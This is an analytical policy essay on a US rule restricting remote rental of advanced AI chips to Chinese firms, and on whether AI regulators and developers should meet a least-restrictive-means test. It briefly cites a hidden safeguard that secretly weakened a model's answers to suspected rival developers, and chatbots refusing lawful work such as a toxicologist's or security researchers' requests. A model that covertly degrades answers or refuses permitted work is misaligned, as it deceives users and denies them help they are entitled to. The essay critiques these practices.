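The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Since November 2023 it has also required a licence to send them to a company in any country if the company or its parent has headquarters in China, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). However, under the Commerce Department's earlier advice that cloud access is not an export, data centres abroad could rent out chips to Chinese customers who couldn't have imported them, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

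A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts these rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how it works:

1. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in certain countries. These are Macau and the countries under a U.S. arms embargo, including China.
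2. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), in one data centre or several that operate as a unified whole.
3. The rule also covers later changes of use, such as a data centre that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips.
4. Data centres that already provide this much compute to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

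A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files reports.

TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s. At 40% of their maximum speed, they would take about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours to train on a version of the H100 made for China, or about five months on 760 such chips. A customer just under the limit could train a useful model but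 would struggle to keep up with the leading developers.

### The aim of the rule and whether it helps

Officials have stated the aim in two ways. In its announcement, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), said the rule should prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in other countries. This wording makes the rule almost necessary by definition, since an alternative that allowed any such rental would fail. The text of the rule is more useful. As Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes it, the rule is meant to hinder companies in "countries of concern" from using American chips to "train advanced SI models". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term.)

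Some evidence suggests that the rule will contribute to this aim. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas compute entirely. Since Moonshot makes the leading open model, this delay would also give defenders more time to prepare. But hospitals and businesses that use its models would wait longer for better ones.

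The rule is aimed at training, but its licence requirement covers any use of that much compute. A Chinese retailer that rents 800 H100s to run product searches counts towards the limit as much as a laboratory training a frontier model. China's Commerce Ministry has warned of countermeasures (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026), so the burden may eventually reach American companies unconnected to data centres.

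### Lighter ways to control rented compute

Reporting alone would not achieve the aim. Officials would learn that a Chinese developer was renting thousands of chips, but the training would continue. At least three other changes would leave some control in place at a lower burden:

- Count each customer separately. Wiley describes the threshold as compute for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If the rule adds all the Chinese customers in a data centre together, ten firms with 80 H100s each would cross the limit, though none could train a frontier model alone. A separate limit for each corporate group would spare them, provided that the data centre checked for firms secretly working together.
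- Exempt uses other than training. Large training runs tend to keep many closely connected chips busy for weeks, so a provider could often recognise one from usage figures, without reading the customer's data. But developers now do part of their training by having a model produce huge numbers of answers and learn from the best, which can resemble ordinary use. The exemption would need a limit on size as well.
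- Approve data centres that check their customers. In January 2026 Commerce set conditions for licensing exports of some advanced chips to China itself. According to the Federal Register (2026), applicants had to list remote users from China and several other countries, and whoever received the chips had to screen out unauthorised ones. Data centres in other countries could get a general approval on similar terms and avoid a separate application for each purchase.

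Commerce should explain why it set the new limit at 12 million TPP. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes a January 2025 rule, since withdrawn, that treated sales of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer each year, more than twice the new limit, as posing no significant risk to national security. The earlier exception excluded Chinese companies, so a lower limit for them may be justified.

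The Commerce Department has a good case for requiring some form of licence for large rentals to Chinese AI developers, but a weaker case for covering every other Chinese company and every use. A strict test might still uphold the whole rule, since a determined developer could exploit any exemption. If the test tolerates a reasonable loss of effectiveness, counting customers separately looks like the most promising alternative, because data centres are already expected under the rule to find out who owns their customers.

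### The five countries

The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil addresses a different path to harm, in which someone buys chips legally and then smuggles them to China. Johnson reports that Commerce says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of this. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence and doesn't show how much of the problem better enforcement of existing controls could solve. U.S. authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, over possible violations, but suspicions about one company in Singapore are weak evidence that Brazil needs a licence requirement.

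Better enforcement is a more serious alternative here than for rented compute. Smuggling chips to China was already illegal, so more inspectors could reduce it, whereas no amount of inspection would have stopped rentals that were legal. (Morrison Foerster says the new rule makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals. If some were illegal all along, enforcement could have done part of that work too.)

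Another option would be to require chips that report their location. They would reveal if a server sold to Malaysia had been moved to Shenzhen, and would place little burden on a Malaysian university that kept its chips. They would not help when someone rents computing power remotely, because the chips never leave the data centre.

A third alternative is to offer some foreign buyers the terms that American buyers already get. Commerce accepts reports in place of licences for American buyers, presumably because American courts can punish an American company that lies. A Brazilian bank might be nearly as trustworthy if it agreed to inspections and stood to lose all future supplies for lying. Without evidence that this alternative or better enforcement would fail, the licence requirement for the five countries doesn't pass the necessity step.

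Commerce issued the rule without first asking for comments, which it will accept until 19 January 2027. Few people will be able to challenge the rule in court, because the 2018 law that Commerce relied on exempts most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency rules. There is also less reason than usual to defer to the agency's expertise. BIS employs the government's specialists in chip controls, but according to its announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

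## Whether the test should be required

American export controls mostly escape judicial review, but European lawmakers have a general duty of restraint. Ebers (2024) notes in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that EU action "shall not exceed what is necessary" to achieve the aims of the EU treaties, and that those drafting laws must minimize burdens on businesses and citizens.

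There is a good case for requiring every government to pass the test, because governments can fine or imprison people who disobey, and people can't avoid a law by switching suppliers. An AI developer has less power, because it decides what to sell and on what terms, and customers can refuse those terms. Requiring developers to pass the test therefore needs a separate argument.

### The argument from private power

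In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that a private company with power over other people's lawful conduct may restrict it only when necessary, and only in the least restrictive way that deals with the problem. They are writing about AI agents that browse and shop on a user's behalf. Many websites block these agents, and Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over one.

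They draw partly on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI companies, which can influence what users do and think while users have little power over them. It recommends giving users some "counter-control", including explanations they can read and a way to appeal decisions.

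Under the standard that Pattison and colleagues propose, a company must point to a concrete risk. The evidence can come from incidents, audits, observed misuse, or safety tests that establish a credible way for harm to happen, so the company needn't wait for an accident. The restriction must then pass the suitability, necessity and balancing steps. Fraud prevention and server costs can justify a restriction, but speculative scenarios probably can't, and neither can protecting the company's competitive position. The researchers worry that a platform will claim to be protecting security when it wants to push users towards its own agent, and so turn control over access into "a competitive moat".

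The same worry applies to AI developers, although Pattison and colleagues don't discuss developers' safety measures. For example, Anthropic's hidden safeguard on frontier AI research weakened Fable 5's answers for people who might be building rival models. Anthropic may have been sincere about the danger, but a company that only wanted to slow its competitors could have done the same thing. Requiring Anthropic to name the risk and explain why a visible fallback wouldn't work would have helped outsiders tell these motives apart.

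However, part of the argument does not apply when a developer declines to supply a capability. Pattison and colleagues start from something the user is already entitled to do, such as shopping on Amazon, and treat the agent as a tool for doing it. Nobody is already entitled to a model that can write exploits. A developer that declines to supply one withholds help, but leaves the user free to do the work in other ways. The argument is stronger when a developer suspends an account that a business depends on, or forbids customers from using its model for lawful work that competes with the developer's own.

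### The developer's freedom to choose

Companies that block agents answer that they own their websites and needn't help their rivals. American law largely supports them. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer complained that Verizon had not properly shared its telephone network with competitors, and the Supreme Court confirmed that antitrust law generally doesn't require companies to help competitors. Pattison and colleagues reply that they want to change the law. They add that it has long protected screen readers and ad blockers, which also let users decide how to view a company's pages, and that platforms present themselves as neutral forums when it suits them.

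An AI developer has a stronger case than a platform against being required to meet the test, because it doesn't claim to be neutral about what its model helps people do and may have moral reasons for refusing to assist with something that could kill people. If it had to defend every refusal in court, it might also drop useful safeguards to save on legal fees.

American courts are wary of applying the strict test to businesses, even when competitors restrict trade together. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), college athletes challenged limits on the education-related benefits that colleges could offer them, which were set by the association that runs American college sports. The U.S. Supreme Court said a least-restrictive-means test would be "erroneous and overly intrusive". According to Constantine Cannon's *Supreme Court Slams NCAA's Procompetitive Rationale in Unanimous Ruling*, the Court thought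 the test would require judges to second-guess business decisions. Once a business shows that its restraint benefits competition, the challenger must show that the restraint is "patently and inexplicably stricter than is necessary". The athletes still won, so a restraint can fail even this looser test.

### Whether users can go elsewhere

A toxicologist whom one chatbot refuses can try another. Pattison and colleagues accept that leaving is a remedy if the market is competitive. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) offers a way to judge whether it is. A company's terms begin to work like public rules, and endanger people's rights most, when four conditions coincide:

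- the service is important to economic or social life
- the provider is hard to replace
- its decisions are opaque
- the people affected can't get an effective review

Most people can switch to another chatbot when one refuses them. Mistral Large 3, for example, refused almost nothing in the protein-design tests described earlier. Large businesses can also bargain, as they did over Anthropic's data retention rule.

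Leaving a provider is much harder for someone who needs the strongest model for hacking or biology. Few companies make such models, and Anthropic and OpenAI reserve the least restricted versions for vetted customers. There is little public information about rejections or appeals. An independent security researcher whom both companies turn away might have to wait months for a comparable open model. That researcher's situation comes close to meeting all four conditions.

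A developer that relies on this reply also weakens the case for its safeguard, because attackers can go elsewhere too. If an equally capable model will answer the question, the refusal costs the toxicologist a few minutes, but it also costs a poisoner only a few minutes. If no other model will answer, the refusal may protect people, but the toxicologist has nowhere to go. The developer can't say both that its refusal keeps a dangerous ability out of circulation and that honest users can easily find the same ability elsewhere. (It can say that honest users could get access through a vetting programme, provided the programme actually admits them.)

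So the argument from private power justifies a legal duty in a fairly narrow set of cases, where a restriction matters to someone's work and no comparable provider offers the service without it. The developer shouldn't be the final judge of its own restrictions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that companies can improve their procedures by imitating constitutions and courts, but that doing so doesn't give them rightful authority over the public. It favours binding legal limits on the rules companies write for their models, and ways for the people affected to contest those rules.

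A legal duty to apply the test would itself be a burden the government places on developers, so it too should be no heavier than necessary. If requiring developers to publish their reasons for restrictions would correct most of the needless ones, a legislature shouldn't start by letting every disappointed user sue.

### Whether a strict test would block good measures

Critics of the test fear that someone can always imagine a lighter measure. The best-known example is the American ban on asbestos. Under a 1976 law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could restrict a chemical that posed an unreasonable risk, but had to use the "least burdensome" requirements that gave adequate protection. In 1989, after ten years of work and with a 45,000-page record, the EPA banned nearly all uses of asbestos. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out the ban.

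The EPA had compared its ban only with leaving asbestos unregulated. The court wanted to know how many lives each less burdensome option would save, and at what cost. Rothschild (2023) reports in *Unreasonable Risk* that the EPA never again tried to use this power to ban a chemical already on the market. Congress removed the requirement in 2016. Morgan Lewis' *EPA Announces Ban on Chrysotile Asbestos* (2024) quotes a description of the requirement as "paralyzing" and notes that the new asbestos ban was the first rule the EPA completed under the amended law, 33 years after the court's decision. Rothschild cites recent studies estimating that asbestos exposure kills more than 40,000 Americans a year.

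Rothschild thinks the usual account of this failure is wrong. Using archives that few outsiders had seen, she argues that the EPA could have justified the ban if it had put figures on all the health benefits, and that a dispute with the White House budget office over which agency should deal with asbestos also contributed to the failure. She adds that similar problems have continued since 2016. Her evidence is a good reply to the claim that weighing costs and benefits doomed the ban, but a weaker defence of the "least burdensome" requirement, because the EPA would still have had to do a separate calculation for each less burdensome option.

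An AI regulator would find this task harder, because the possible filters are practically unlimited. The trade-law rule described earlier would help, because the regulator would have to address only the alternatives that challengers name. It would not have helped the EPA, because the statute listed the options the agency failed to examine.

Other critics fear the opposite, that the test will block nothing because a lighter measure is almost never *equally* effective. Both fears are reasonable, but they apply to different versions of the test. The government will often lose if it must disprove every alternative, but it will nearly always win if challengers must prove that an alternative is exactly as effective. A legislature that adopts the test should therefore decide who has the burden of proof and how much less effective an alternative may be, instead of leaving both questions to the first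 judge.

### Speed and the politics of delay

AI can change faster than officials can justify a rule. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed it in summer 2024, but the governor vetoed it. By January 2025, DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If officials had to compare every alternative before each change to such a rule, they would fall even further behind.

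A government or developer can avoid most of the delay by acting first and writing its finding within a few days. Lawsuits are a bigger problem, because the asbestos case took about two years after the EPA finished its work. A court can reduce this problem by leaving a challenged rule in force while it considers the case, at least when the threatened harm is irreversible.

The delay also helps companies that want no rule at all. To defeat a regulation, a company can propose a lighter alternative that it has no intention of adopting. The test makes this tactic attractive because it applies only to restrictions. If officials do nothing about a dangerous model, nobody has to justify their inaction.

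One remedy is to make the alternative binding. A developer that defeats a licensing rule by arguing that independent testing would work as well should have to accept independent testing. Where the law allows, a court could impose the lighter measure instead of just striking down the heavier one. Companies would then have less reason to propose measures they don't believe in.

### Rival standards on one example

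A legislature could also choose a different standard altogether. Suppose a developer must decide how its chatbot should handle virology questions. The figures here are invented, in millions of dollars a year:

| Safeguard | Expected harm that remains | Burden on users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| Narrow filter | 20 | 10 |
| Narrow filter plus human review | 10 | 30 |
| Broad filter | 4 | 90 |
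| Block on all virology | 4 | 200 |

The standards lead to different choices:

| Standard | Result |
|---|---|
| Cost–benefit analysis | Narrow filter |
| Reasonableness, weighted towards safety | Narrow filter plus human review |
| Risk reduced "as far as possible" | Broad filter or block on all virology |
| Fixed prohibition on virology help | Block on all virology |
| Strict least-restrictive-means test | Anything except the block on all virology |

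Cost–benefit analysis favours the narrow filter because its harm and burden add up to $30 million, the lowest total. This result depends on the estimates. If the expected harm were 20 times as large in every row, the broad filter would have the lowest total.

*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) recommends a standard of reasonableness. Common-law courts consider four things when deciding whether someone was negligent: how likely the harm was, how severe it would be, what precautions would have cost, and how much they would have reduced the activity's usefulness. For example, a speed limit of 5 km/h would prevent many deaths but make cars nearly useless.

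Fraser and Bello y Villarino want safety to count for more than cost. They favour a British standard that requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under it, a company can skip a precaution only if the burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In the example, adding human review costs $20 million and prevents $10 million of harm, a ratio of two to one. Moving on to the broad filter costs another $60 million and prevents another $6 million of harm, a ratio of ten to one. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than three to one, the developer must add the review but not the broad filter. Some regulators accept a higher ratio for graver risks, so a possible pandemic might justify the broad filter too.

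Under a literal "as far as possible" standard, burden doesn't count. The developer must get the remaining harm down to $4 million and has no reason to prefer the broad filter to the total block. The European Commission proposed this wording for high-risk AI systems in 2021, having already insisted on a similarly literal reading for medical devices. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, the bodies that certify devices reported that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk, since it could always add "just one more" measure. The standard did not stop manufacturers from considering cost, but it encouraged them to hide it, and some consultants advised them to keep their economic analysis in a separate document.

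The final AI Act requires risk to be reduced "as far as technically feasible" and the remaining risk to be acceptable. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* interprets this as close to the British standard.

The Act also bans some practices outright, including some kinds of social scoring. A ban is quick to apply and hard to evade with a clever estimate, so it suits acts that almost nobody defends. Winter and Bullock observe that hardly anyone would leave private ownership of nuclear weapons to the market. But if a legislature bans too much, nobody can correct the mistake case by case. Ebers, whose research had support from a technology trade association, objects that EU lawmakers never set out criteria for what made a risk unacceptable. He also cautions against relying on cost–benefit analysis alone, since a grave harm to one person can disappear in a society-wide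 total.

Even a ban may need a necessity test for its exceptions. The EU AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public, with exceptions such as searching for missing people. Teichmann notes that necessity and proportionality limit those exceptions.

The strict least-restrictive-means test is the least decisive of the five tests in this example, because it rules out only one of the five options. But it can reject the total block without requiring anyone to estimate the value of a life, since the broad filter is equally safe and less burdensome. It therefore works better as a check alongside a reasonableness standard than as a replacement for one.

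### A strict test only for severe burdens

To some extent, American free-speech law already reserves the strict test for heavier restrictions. In *Paxton*, the U.S. Supreme Court said the late-night rule in the *Playboy* case had triggered strict scrutiny because it silenced 30 to 50% of adult programming. The Court also worried that applying strict scrutiny to the Texas age-check law would endanger the age checks that shops have carried out for decades, and it called the test "ill suited for such nuanced work".

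For AI, the strict test could apply to a permanent ban on publishing weights, the exclusion of a whole nationality or profession, or a shutdown lasting more than a few days. Ordinary false positives and short emergency blocks would face only the looser test from *Alston*, which would require a critic to show that the measure was plainly and inexplicably stricter than necessary. This would spare developers from defending every small adjustment to a classifier.

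The strict test must include a tolerance and allow for limited evidence, because almost no measure survives the version described in *Paxton*, and the most burdensome safety measures may be the ones that guard against the worst disasters. A legislature must also decide how to count burdens that are small for each person but large in total. For example, a classifier that wastes one minute for each of 50,000 people a day does no severe harm to any of them, but it wastes about 300,000 hours a year.

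### A duty to publish the alternatives

A lighter proposal would require a developer to consider alternatives and publish its reasons for rejecting them, without letting a court substitute its own decision for the developer's. California and New York already require developers of the most advanced models to publish their policies on catastrophic risks, so lawmakers could require them to include these reasons in the same document. Users and researchers could then point out an option the developer had missed, or ask for the test results behind its claims.

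Developers could treat this as a formality, like the manufacturers with their separate economic analyses. But American consumer law gives published reasons some force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads customers about something likely to affect their choices. Pattison and colleagues argue that a platform may break this rule if it quietly blocks agents while appearing to offer full access. A developer could face a similar complaint if it published one reason for a restriction while acting on another, or if it secretly weakened its answers. Anthropic might have replied to a complaint about weakened answers that it had disclosed the Fable 5 safeguard in the system card.

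In most cases, this duty suits developers better than a full least-restrictive-means test. Developers stay free to decide what to sell, and customers get the information they need to choose another provider. The duty does little for people with no other provider, such as some security researchers, so they also need a way to appeal to an outside body.

### Building capacity before restricting

Winter and Bullock want governments to start building expertise in regulating AI now but not to restrict anyone yet, in case they later regret the restrictions. Their case for this approach, which they call "radical optionality", assumes that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. It also assumes that AI's military uses will eventually force governments to oversee it, and that learning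 to do this well takes years.

Their proposals include confidential reports to government, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security against theft and higher pay for technical staff. They also suggest rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. Most of these would easily pass a least-restrictive-means test. They estimate that the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to email the government once every few months. Audits are more intrusive, since an auditor may see trade secrets, but they still leave the developer free to release its model.

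The proposals would also make later tests of necessity more reliable, because a government can't compare safeguards if it has no staff who understand them. For example, better-prepared officials might have checked Amazon's findings against weaker models before the June order that shut down Fable 5, as Anthropic did after it.

Winter and Bullock acknowledge that a government with more power to regulate may use it too soon or abuse it. They therefore leave wider emergency powers off their list, citing a dispute in which they believe the U.S. Department of War misused such powers to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. They propose oversight by elected officials and favor powers that are hard to abuse, such as testing models. This is sensible, but an agency that finds a serious danger in a test also needs legal authority to act on it.

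They are less convincing on cost. They argue that even a 5% chance of helping would justify almost any spending, given how much is at stake. The same reasoning made almost any restriction pass when the possible loss was very large. It would equally justify 20 programmes that compete for the same few experts, so governments would still have to choose which capacity to build first.

Waiting to restrict is also riskier with open weights because nobody can recall them, so lawmakers would need to agree on a trigger beforehand. For example, they might bar a developer from publishing a model for 90 days if government tests show that it gives amateurs substantial help with a pathogen. Lawmakers could debate the threshold and less restrictive alternatives before any particular company's model was at stake.
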